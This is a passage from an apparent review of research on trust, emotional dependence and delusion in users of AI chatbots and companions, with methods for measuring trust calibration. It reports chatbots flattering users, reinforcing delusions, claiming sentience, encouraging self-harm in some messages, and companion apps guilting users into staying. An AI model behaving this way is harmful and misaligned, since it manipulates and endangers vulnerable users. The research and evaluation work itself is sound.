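The last row is the weakest evidence of cause and effect, though it causes the most worry. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer. The advantage for voice is also less certain than random assignment suggests, because the analysis compared people who used the chatbot for equal lengths of time, and voice itself made people talk longer (an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text). The advantage shrank or disappeared among heavier users.

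Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so these changes could have come from holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues pointed out.

The effects were small, but participants chatted for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial is reassuring about ordinary adults who chat for a few minutes a day, but it provides little information about a depressed student who talks to a companion until three in the morning.

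In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, which suggests that high trust early on is worth following up. Dependence also rose more steeply with daily use among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who could choose any topic. A carer who looks only for intimate conversations could therefore miss someone who has come to depend on the agent for impersonal matters.

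### Loneliness after a week and after a year

AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. They were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The control group's loneliness fell too, perhaps because a daily check-in from researchers felt caring. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it may have missed those who disliked the chatbot and dropped out.

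A 21-day trial casts doubt on the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later. But the participants had not turned to a companion out of loneliness, and some apps do more than others to keep people talking. The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics that increased engagement, such as making the user feel guilty.

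Surveys of existing users are less encouraging, though hard to interpret. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users of companion chatbots had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to a chatbot because they already had few friends.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. They reached 439 of these users again about 12 months later, and 108 of them had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who continued, the number whose descriptions of the chatbot included companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for company and confide in them a year later, so someone who starts using a chatbot for entertainment may later use it for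 company.

Continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The estimated effect was tiny. A user whose engagement was one standard deviation higher would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being through reduced contact. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, contact and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. A user who became depressed might have withdrawn from friends and then used the chatbot more. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who fared worst may have been among them.

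Diel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions. This would reconcile most of the results. Lonely people turn to companion chatbots, many feel better that evening, and some then make less effort to see other people. A service that offers a companion chatbot to isolated people should therefore ask them every few months how often they see others, as well as whether they like the chatbot.

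### Ordinary reliance and over-reliance

Over-reliance is easy to identify when an agent gives a wrong dose and the user takes it. When a user seeks comfort, there is no comparable error to identify. *From Reliance to Overreliance* therefore defines emotional over-reliance by how a person uses the agent, not how much. A person who talks to an agent for comfort every night relies on it. This becomes over-reliance when it turns compulsive, excludes other people, or weakens the person's ability to make their own decisions.

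The researchers applied this distinction to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing conversations that were purely fictional role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours relevant to over-reliance, such as confiding private matters or claiming that only the AI could meet one's needs. They separately looked for 35 kinds of harm connected with the relationship.

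They found at least one of the behaviours in 72 transcripts (63%) and harm in 12 (10.5%). The most common behaviour was treating the agent as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 transcripts. Open statements that the user no longer needed to talk to others appeared in only five. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

The paper calls one of the 14 behaviours parasocial trust, which means treating the agent's personal advice or its assessment of the user as credible. Psychologists use "parasocial" for one-sided ties, such as a viewer's feelings for a television presenter. Annotators found this behaviour 201 times, in 22 transcripts. It occurred alongside harm 21 times, about once for every ten instances. In a related behaviour, emotional deference, the user goes further and lets the agent judge matters such as whether they are overthinking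 a relationship. One man repeatedly asked a character called Psychologist to interpret a girl's behaviour, and eventually asked whether he should just carry on living as he had been.

Eleven of the 21 overlaps between parasocial trust and harm were cases of dependency. This makes the link partly circular, because the paper counts emotional dependence as a behaviour and dependency as a harm. Some of its examples of harm are also debatable. One woman felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests, which could equally be a sign of good advice. The paper's examples of dependency include a woman who thanked her chatbot for making her feel better.

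The figures could also be too low, since someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the agent. The transcripts are even less informative about change over time, because half of the 63 users whose records had usable dates had histories spanning about two hours or less. The study therefore identifies behaviour that deserves attention but can't show whether ordinary reliance grows into over-reliance, or how quickly.

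### How conversations reinforce a delusion

Press reports and lawsuits describe people who came to hold false beliefs over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a 54-year-old woman in Los Angeles, a ChatGPT user, who went to a beach for a sunset date with a writer who never came. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines such conversations using 391,562 messages from 19 users. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample the researchers checked, its labels matched their majority view 78% of the time.

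The logs suggest how a conversation can reinforce a delusion:

1. The user offers an idea and the chatbot restates it, often extending it. About 36% of the chatbots' messages contained such a summary.
2. The chatbot treats the idea or the user as important. About 37% of its messages did this, including one that described a user's remark as worth billions of dollars.
3. If evidence against the idea comes up, the chatbot sometimes explains it away.
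4. The relationship becomes part of the belief. When users expressed romantic interest, chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that they were sentient.
5. The conversation continues. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they did after other messages.
6. The user carries the belief into new conversations. One user pasted in a ritual text that the chatbot had written to preserve its personality, and the chatbot then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

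Not every user went through all six steps. Moore and colleagues measured which kinds of message tended to occur close together but did not test whether one caused the next. Romantic messages may prolong a conversation, or people may become romantic in conversations that would have been long anyway.

Repeated agreement from a chatbot can mislead even a person who reasons well, if they overestimate how reliably it distinguishes true claims from false ones. Suppose a man thinks his theory of physics has a 10% chance of being right, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one. If he treats five endorsements as independent evidence, he should raise his estimate to 78%. But if the chatbot endorses every theory, its endorsements provide no evidence and the chance is still 10%.

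In the logs, nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel. One user started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots responded by discouraging self-harm or suggesting outside help in 56% of these cases, and by encouraging or facilitating self-harm in 10%. The paper gives both 17% and 33% as the rate at which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, so neither figure is safe to quote alone.

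The study cannot be used to estimate how common such delusions are, because the researchers selected all 19 users for having them. Some users answered an online survey for people harmed by chatbots, which the team publicised on social media and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers then excluded logs without signs of delusion.

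The study also has no comparison group, so although chatbots flattered these users in more than 70% of messages, they may have flattered people who stayed well just as often. Without medical records, the researchers could not establish which users were ill before they started using chatbots. Only four users gave their age, all between 30 and 55, so the logs provide no specific guidance on teenagers or people with dementia.

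About 81% of the chats involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The newest of the models that Aquilina and colleagues tested rarely validated a simulated user's delusion over 16 turns. Those results are encouraging, but an agent has far more chances to fail when a user returns every day for two months.

### The case for scepticism

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) found no clear evidence that chatbots cause particular mental illnesses. A person developing psychosis may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness. Before chatbots, that person would have fixated on the radio or the neighbours. People with mania often sleep little and write a great deal, so their chat logs would be long even if the chatbot did nothing to worsen their illness.

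Sceptics also doubt that strong feelings for an agent amount to attachment or addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control, neglecting other priorities or continuing despite harm. None of the 12 studies established either, although they did show that people form bonds that matter to them. In one survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the app.

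Poor questionnaires make dependence look better understood than it is. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, five of which used addiction frameworks to study what was really attachment. Diel and colleagues add that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A man with aphasia who uses an agent to write to his landlord would struggle without it, but a scale that counted this as addiction would be misleading.

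The research is also weak overall. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical works on chatbot engagement and dependence and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six. The review that Dolan describes is also limited because the records of its original search did not survive and it did not cover every relevant study.

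Other researchers read the evidence more pessimistically. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Dupré (2026) reports on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and self-harm. The paper draws on existing research, so its evidence can't be stronger than the studies behind it.

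As sceptics point out, nobody has shown that chatbots cause a particular illness or a new addiction. This is limited reassurance, because the existing studies could easily miss a rare harm. A carer also does not need a diagnosis to act. If a man has stopped eating with his neighbours so that he can talk to his companion chatbot, that is a problem whether or not it meets the definition of addiction.

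### When the agent changes

A single update can make trust that users built over months misplaced. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that it had not specifically tested for sycophancy before the release. Users in a trial had liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

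The people with the most experience of an agent may be the most exposed when an update makes it worse. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder had asked ChatGPT for months whether her plans were sensible, and it had usually urged caution. If the updated version praised a plan to stop her medicine, she would have reason to take the praise seriously, because earlier answers had rarely included any. A new user would not have that reason.

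Removing an agent can distress users who have become attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with notice.

Users of chatbots other than ChatGPT react in similar ways. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. Grief alone doesn't show that the relationship was unhealthy, since people also grieve for pets and old homes. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review, notes that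 the evidence does not establish that emotional dependence on companions is a clinical disorder.

Losing an agent could be dangerous for a few people. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users often feared the developer would erase "their" chatbot, and these fears seemed to feed delusions about AI companies. One user wanted to kill people at a company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend.

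When an agent that people love is also harming some of them, keeping it available prolongs the harm, but removing it suddenly distresses those who depend on it. The April update was easier to withdraw because few people could have grown attached to it in a few days, whereas GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. This is a good reason to test for sycophancy before release, when nobody depends on the model. A developer that must later retire a model can give several weeks' notice, explain what will change and let users keep their conversations, unless the danger is urgent.

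A clinic or care home that receives notice of a change to the agent can retest it, warn people who use it every day and check on them in the following week. Someone with dementia may forget the warning and think that a friend has turned cold.

### Signs that a carer or monitor can watch for

The number of hours someone spends with an agent is a poor guide by itself. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or heavy reliance on the agent to cope with distress. A change in the person's life is more informative, so a carer should note at the start how often the person sees others and whom they ask for advice. The following signs deserve a conversation:

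- The person thinks about the agent constantly, or becomes distressed when trying to stop.
- Sleep, work, study or relationships suffer, and the person carries on anyway.
- They see fewer people than they did three months ago, or hide how much they use the agent.
- They have moved from everyday questions to medicines, money or legal matters without checking the answers elsewhere.
- They ask the agent to make decisions that they used to make themselves.
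- They believe that only the agent understands or cares about them.
- They become unusually upset when the agent is unavailable or its manner changes.
- They believe that the agent is conscious, has chosen them for a mission or has helped them make a great discovery.
- They act on such a belief, for example by spending savings, travelling to meet someone or stopping treatment.

UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on Reddit users who considered themselves addicted, and describes signs such as preoccupation, distress at stopping and damage to daily life. Nobody knows how often these signs appear in people who are doing well, so a single sign is a reason to ask questions, not to take the phone away. Distress at stopping and damage to daily life need a clinician's prompt attention, and any mention of suicide or violence needs it immediately.

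Developers can look for some of these patterns automatically. *From Reliance to Overreliance* tested openly available language models and found that they detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well in at least one configuration. But 20% of the messages in the test sets showed the behaviour being tested, whereas parasocial trust appeared in only about 1.6% of users' messages overall. If a detector found 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages, 92% of its flags would be correct in the test set, but only about 42% would be correct in ordinary conversations. A person should therefore review a pattern of flags before anyone acts on it.

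Such monitoring also means reading people's most private conversations, and some users who learn of it may move to an app that doesn't monitor them. The developer should tell users about the monitoring, keep as little of the text as possible and never use that text to increase engagement. A relative can learn much of the same without reading the conversations, by asking the user every week or two who else they have talked to and what the agent has advised.

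## Measuring trust and comparing it with performance

Judging whether a user trusts an agent too much requires measuring both how well that user expects the agent to serve them and how well it actually does. A relative who asks every week what the agent has advised may notice the user's trust rising, but not whether it has risen too far. Tests with users can measure how well the agent serves them. Their expectations are harder to measure because what people say about their trust, what they predict and what they do are often inconsistent.

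### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI," but their questionnaires cover different things. De Duro (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, tested six statements on 1,000 Americans and separated cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence, from affective trust, which is emotional. The Human-Computer Trust scale, described in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), has five parts: understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith. If an evaluator adds the parts together, someone who is fond of an agent but doubts its facts may get the same score as someone who finds it cold but accurate. These users need different help, so the evaluator should report the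 parts separately.

A general trust score may also barely change with how well the system performs. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 418 UK adults each saw 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. The study used five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some than on others. The set people saw explained about 6% of the variation in their ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2% in their scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire they completed afterwards.

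Adding more questions about each answer may not help. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on separate scales, but the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Evaluators who want to distinguish these ideas have to explain them first. For many vulnerable users, one simple question would work just as well.

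High trust scores also predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their reports explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI when they should.

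### Stated expectations

A more useful question is "How many of its next ten answers will be right for you?" The reply is on the same scale as a test result, so an evaluator can subtract one from the other. The evaluator should ask about each task separately, because a user may expect nine right answers about letters and six about medicines.

People can estimate an AI's accuracy without thinking carefully, so Ventura and colleagues offered a bonus to the tenth of participants whose estimates were closest. This rewarded careful thought without rewarding high or low trust. The estimates still did not get more accurate over the 15 cases, but participants never found out which of the AI's predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from.

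### Behaviour

An evaluator can instead watch whether people follow the agent's advice, check it elsewhere, or switch from their own answer to the agent's. These measures don't depend on what people mean by "trust", but each is ambiguous by itself. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 experiments counted how often people agreed with the AI and eight counted how often they switched. Neither count distinguishes a user who sensibly accepts good advice from one who accepts bad advice. Someone who rings a pharmacist before following the agent also looks the same as someone who follows it without checking, unless the evaluator records the call.

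Another approach is to let people choose who does the task. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to estimate the calories in plates of food and to choose between their own judgement and an agent's. They called it "inconsistency" when people relied on whichever they trusted less. A woman with stomach pain who follows a chatbot she doubts because no clinic is nearby might be an example.

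Inferring trust from ordinary conversations would spare users a test, but it proved difficult in a study of 3,025 messages that people had sent to a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines (Friedman, Sedoc and colleagues, 2022, *VIRATrustData*). Annotators could find no clear level of trust in 62% of the messages. Another 25% showed distrust of the vaccine or of institutions, and only 1% showed distrust of the chatbot. The best of three automated classifiers found fewer than a third of the messages that showed distrust of the chatbot.

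That 1% is probably too low. The researchers left out conversations containing abusive language, where distrust of the chatbot may have been more common, and people who distrust a chatbot can leave without saying why. A transcript that contains no expression of distrust is therefore poor evidence of trust. Edwards and Sanoubari recommend combining questionnaires, behaviour and physical signs such as heart rate. This makes sense, although a frightened patient's heart could race for many reasons besides the agent.

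### Children, people with dementia and people who agree to please

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers, so researchers know little about how these measures work with vulnerable users. Evaluators should expect at least the following problems.

| | Children | People with dementia | People who agree to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | May not know what "reliable" means, or may answer about liking | May answer from today's mood because they have forgotten earlier conversations | May agree with every statement |
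| Stated expectation | May not understand "seven out of ten" | May have forgotten the agent's mistakes | May give a high number out of politeness |
| Behaviour | May follow the agent because an adult set the task | May forget the advice, which looks like rejecting it | May follow the agent because they think the tester wants them to |

Simple changes could reduce these problems, though an evaluator should try them on a few people first. A child can sort ten cards into answers they expect to be right and answers they expect to be wrong, after practising with something familiar such as a friend's guesses about the weather. The evaluator can ask a person with dementia straight after each answer, "Would you do this now, or ask somebody first?" If the person's reply changes from hour to hour, the evaluator should rely more on what they do at home and on what a carer sees. Carers can be wrong too,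 because they may describe their own trust in the agent rather than the person's.

To detect agreement out of politeness, the evaluator can include two opposite statements, such as "I would follow its advice" and "I would not follow its advice." If someone agrees with both, their answers don't show whether they trust the agent. It also helps if the person asking has no connection with the service and makes both choices sound respectable: "Some people would take the tablet, and others would ring the pharmacy. What would you do?"

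When measures of trust disagree, averaging them hides the most useful information. If a man says he trusts the agent completely but never acts on its advice, the evaluator should find out why. He may have said it out of politeness, or he may forget the advice or be unable to get to the shop.

### The gap between expectation and performance

The gap is the accuracy a user expects minus the accuracy the agent achieves with that user:

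gap = expected accuracy − observed accuracy

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring trust during use, counts trust as well calibrated when the gap is within a set tolerance of zero. The tolerance should be narrower where the risk is higher. A developer might accept a gap of 10 points for rewriting letters but only 3 for advice on medicines.

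Small gaps between trust and performance are hard to measure. If an agent answers 80 of a user's 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy for that user could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. With 16 correct answers out of 20, the range is 58% to 92%. Enforcing a tolerance of 3 points would take about 700 questions, which is too many to ask one patient, so the evaluator would have to pool results from similar users.

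The gap can also be zero when large errors cancel out. Suppose a user is 95% confident in 50 of an agent's answers and 65% confident in another 50, and the agent is right on 80% of each. Her average confidence is 80%, which matches the agent's accuracy, but she is 15 points too confident about half of the answers and 15 points too doubtful about the rest. Steyvers and colleagues used a measure that detects such errors, called expected calibration error. The evaluator groups answers by the user's confidence, finds the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. In this example, the calibration error is 15 points. In the multiple-choice part of the study, people's calibration error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

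Even this measure misses poor resolution, as when a user is 80% confident in everything the agent says, although it is right 95% of the time about letters and 65% about medicines. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy for each subject.

### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

The gap describes what a user believes about the agent in general, but safety depends on what the user does with each of its answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates to measure this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The user answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

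- The rate of accepting correct advice is the share of cases in which the user was wrong, the advice was right, and the user switched to it.
- The rate of rejecting wrong advice is the share of cases in which the user was right, the advice was wrong, and the user kept their own answer.

The denominator of the first rate includes only questions where the user was wrong and the advice was right, and that of the second includes only questions where the user was right and the advice was wrong. Many earlier studies counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, including answers the user would have got wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues wanted to separate people the AI had misled from people it had only failed to help.

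Schemmer and colleagues tested the rates by asking 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was about 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants accepted correct advice 29.6% of the time and rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But participants also kept their own answer 70.4% of the time when the advice was right, so they seem to have stuck to their first answers almost regardless of the advice.

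Discernment can be measured by adding the rate of accepting correct advice to the rate of rejecting wrong advice, then subtracting 1. The result is 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and 1 for someone who always chooses correctly. In the hotel experiment it was about 0.01. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, acceptance of correct advice rose to 38.9% and rejection of wrong advice hardly changed, at 69.5%, so discernment rose to 0.08.

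By contrast, participants with more general trust in the AI were slightly better at accepting correct advice and slightly worse at rejecting wrong advice, although they rated their trust only after the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also distinguishes mathematically between a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general tendency to accept advice. An evaluator who reports only how often people accept correct advice, or only how often they reject wrong advice, can mistake a change in tendency for a change in ability. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that included examples led people to accept correct advice more often and reject wrong advice less often.

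A single combined score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased how often people relied on the AI appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without).

Asking people to answer first also changes what the evaluator is measuring. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may make people think harder or hold on to their first answer, so they may follow the agent less than they would at home. Many vulnerable users consult an agent because they have no answer of their own, and a person with dementia may forget the first answer before giving the second. The researchers suggest estimating the first answer from people who did the task without advice. A clinic could use a separate group of similar patients, but this would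 give rates for the group, not for any one patient.

### Two users and 100 questions each

In an invented example, users A and B each answer 100 questions about their health, first alone and then with the same agent. The agent does worse for B because B leaves out important facts.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the agent | 60 | 40 |
| Agent right | 80 | 65 |
| Both right | 48 | 26 |
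| Only the agent right | 32 | 39 |
| Only the user right | 12 | 14 |
| Neither right | 8 | 21 |
| Correct answers the user expects from the agent | 85 | 90 |
| Gap | 5 points | 25 points |
| Rate of accepting correct advice | 0.75 | 1 |
| Rate of rejecting wrong advice | 0.75 | 0 |
| Right at the end | 81 | 65 |

A keeps the 48 answers that both A and the agent got right, accepts 24 of the 32 that only the agent got right, and keeps 9 of the 12 that only A got right, for a total of 81. B accepts all of the agent's answers, so B scores 65, the same as the agent. A's gap of 5 points is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 questions, but B's gap of 25 points is clear evidence of over-trust.

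An obvious response is to warn B that the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the warning makes B doubt all advice equally, so that both rates become 0.5. Alternatively, suppose B gets help that identifies half of the wrong advice without making B doubt the rest.

| | Accepts correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | B's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 26 + 39 + 0 = 65 |
| General warning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26 + 19.5 + 7 = 52.5 |
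| Help with spotting wrong advice | 1 | 0.5 | 26 + 39 + 7 = 72 |

The warning leaves B with 12.5 fewer correct answers, even if it also lowers B's expectation from 90 to 65 and closes the gap. B's discernment is zero both before and after the warning, but rises to 0.5, the same as A's, with the targeted help. B therefore needs more discernment rather than less trust overall. An evaluator who measured only the gap would have recorded the harmful warning as a success.

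According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone when the person gains more correct answers by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. A gains 9 and loses 8, so A beats the agent by one. After the warning, B gains 7 and loses 19.5. If B can spot only half of the wrong advice, B must reject less than about 18% of the correct advice to do better than the agent.

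By their definition, reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. That standard is demanding for B, who can't beat the agent by accepting all its answers but still gets 25 more right than without it. That gain matters a great deal to someone who has nobody else to ask.

The example also assumes that B's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. In practice, both may get a question wrong because B has forgotten a relevant fact, which leaves fewer questions that only B gets right. If there were 6 of these instead of 14, B would gain only 3 correct answers by spotting half of the wrong advice.

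An agent can also aid discernment by signalling when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can produce better decisions if its confidence is a better guide to its mistakes. Suppose a second agent is right on only 60 of B's questions, but its expressions of doubt let B reject half of its wrong advice while accepting all of its correct advice. B would then get 68 right, three more than by accepting everything from the more accurate agent.

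Finally, A and B should not automatically get the same help. In *Knowing about knowing* (2023), a tutorial improved reliance among people who had overrated their own ability, but could worsen it among those who had underrated theirs. Averaging over both groups might have hidden the harm.

### When some mistakes matter more

Counting correct answers gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a bad tip about a cold. The evaluator can correct this by giving each kind of mistake its own weight, for example by counting a missed emergency as ten ordinary mistakes. Suppose ten of the questions on which B and the agent disagree concern emergencies. B is right about eight, for example by wanting to call an ambulance when the agent recommends rest, and the agent is right about the other two.

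| | All mistakes | Missed emergencies | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B accepts everything | 35 | 8 | 107 |
| After the general warning | 47.5 | 5 | 92.5 |
| With help spotting wrong advice | 28 | 4 | 64 |

The general warning starts to look better than doing nothing once a missed emergency counts as more than about five ordinary mistakes, although B still gets fewer answers right. The targeted help remains the best option whatever weight a missed emergency has.

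A beat the agent by one answer, but weighting mistakes by their stakes can also reverse that result. Suppose one of the eight pieces of correct advice that A rejected was to call an ambulance, and the agent alone would have missed no emergencies. A's 19 mistakes would then count as 28, compared with 20 for the agent, so A would have done better to follow the agent's advice every time.

The weights are value judgements, and people can reasonably disagree about them. Clinicians and people like the intended users should set them before the test, so that nobody can choose weights afterwards that favour a product. The evaluator should also publish the unweighted counts. Unnecessary trips to hospital need their own weight because they cost money and exhaust frail people.

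Two users with the same accuracy can also make opposite mistakes, such as calling an ambulance for indigestion and staying at home with chest pain. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that measures of accuracy and agreement do not show whether a system has changed how much evidence people need before they act. Its results suggest that expertise does not protect people from this shift. An evaluator should therefore report missed emergencies and false alarms separately. Because emergencies are rare, the test needs extra emergency cases. The evaluator can then weight these cases by their normal frequency to estimate everyday performance.

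### When trust is warranted

Nobody can calculate a weighted score before every conversation, so services also need conditions for deciding when a user may reasonably depend on an answer. Ferreira, Tukaiev and Giannouli (2026), in *Governing Generative AI for Healthy Ageing*, propose four for older adults:

- Someone can check the answer against a reliable source.
- The amount of oversight fits the person's abilities and the risk.
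- Somebody has assessed the harm that a wrong answer could do, including to the person's dignity and social life.
- The person can reverse the decision if it turns out to be wrong.

One proposal gives the example of an 82-year-old with mild cognitive impairment who asks an agent whether to stop taking sleeping tablets because of dizziness. A pharmacist could check the answer, but the patient may not be able to. A wrong answer could lead to a fall, and the harm may be irreversible. Under the proposal, the agent would not recommend stopping the tablets. Its reply would encourage the patient to consult a clinician and include sources and safety warnings, and a professional would have to approve it.

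The four conditions cover risks that accuracy does not measure. An agent that is right 99% of the time may still be unsafe for this patient if nobody would catch a wrong answer and a fall could break a hip. But the proposal requires all four conditions at once, which seems too strict for everyday use. Checking can reasonably be skipped when a mistake is easy to reverse and does little harm, as with a film suggestion, but advice about insulin should meet every condition. Approval by a professional also takes time, and a dizzy person alone at night needs to be told immediately to sit down and how to get help.

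Ferreira and colleagues also propose a Trust Calibration Ratio, which divides the number of verified answers a user relied on by the total number they relied on. A carer could estimate this from a week's diary. If someone acted on 20 answers and had 10 of them checked, the ratio is 0.5. It would be the same whether the unchecked answers concerned recipes or insulin, and it doesn't reflect how many answers were right. Someone who followed one verified answer and ignored the rest of an agent's good advice would score a perfect 1. The ratio is better used as a measure of checking than of calibration, and only for subjects where checking matters. The framework is conceptual, and Ferreira and colleagues have yet to test it with older people.

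### Whether accuracy suits companionship

An evaluator cannot calculate a gap between trust and performance for companion conversations that have no correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes the same difficulty with personal and moral advice, such as whether to forgive a brother. A panel could judge the reply instead, but its members' values may differ from the user's. A high score would then show that the agent agrees with the panel, which is a poor reason for the user to trust it.

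Trust questionnaires may also misrepresent how people enjoy a companion. *Embodied Conversational Agents* (2023), which considers animated agents for people living with dementia, argues that current measures of trust ignore the willing suspension of disbelief. A theatre audience can weep for a character without believing that anyone has died. Similarly, a woman who tells an evaluator that her companion cares about her may be playing along, so her answer does not prove that she is deceived. If she has dementia, she may know on Monday that the companion is a program and have forgotten by Thursday. The evaluator can therefore ask her on several days, in a calm moment, what she thinks the companion is.

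Accuracy still matters in parts of the relationship, because companions give information about medicines and appointments, and users form expectations about what their companions can do. An evaluator can ask the woman whether her companion will remember what she said yesterday, keep it private, and call somebody if she falls, then compare her answers with what the product does. If she expects it to call her daughter after a fall and it cannot make calls, her over-trust could kill her, however good the conversation is.

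For the rest, changes in her life, such as how often she sees her friends, are better measures than accuracy. Before she starts, while she can still describe what she wants from the companion, a service should agree with her on what to track.

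## Correcting trust that is too high or too low

When a user expects more or less from an agent than it delivers, the options are to improve the agent for that user, change what the user believes about it, narrow what the agent may do, or bring in another person. Transcripts from testing the user and the agent together usually suggest where to start.

### Choosing what to change

| What the test found | What to try first | Example |
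|---|---|---|
| The agent gives this user worse answers than it could | Improve the agent | It asks about other medicines before recommending a painkiller |
| The user misjudges which answers to rely on, and could act on better information | Change the belief | It tells the nurse that it has not looked at a current leaflet |
| Serious errors fall within one kind of task, and the user would not catch them | Narrow the agent | It explains hospital letters but gives no doses |
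| A wrong decision would be hard to reverse, and nobody can predict which answers are wrong | Bring in a person | A pharmacist confirms any change to a prescription |

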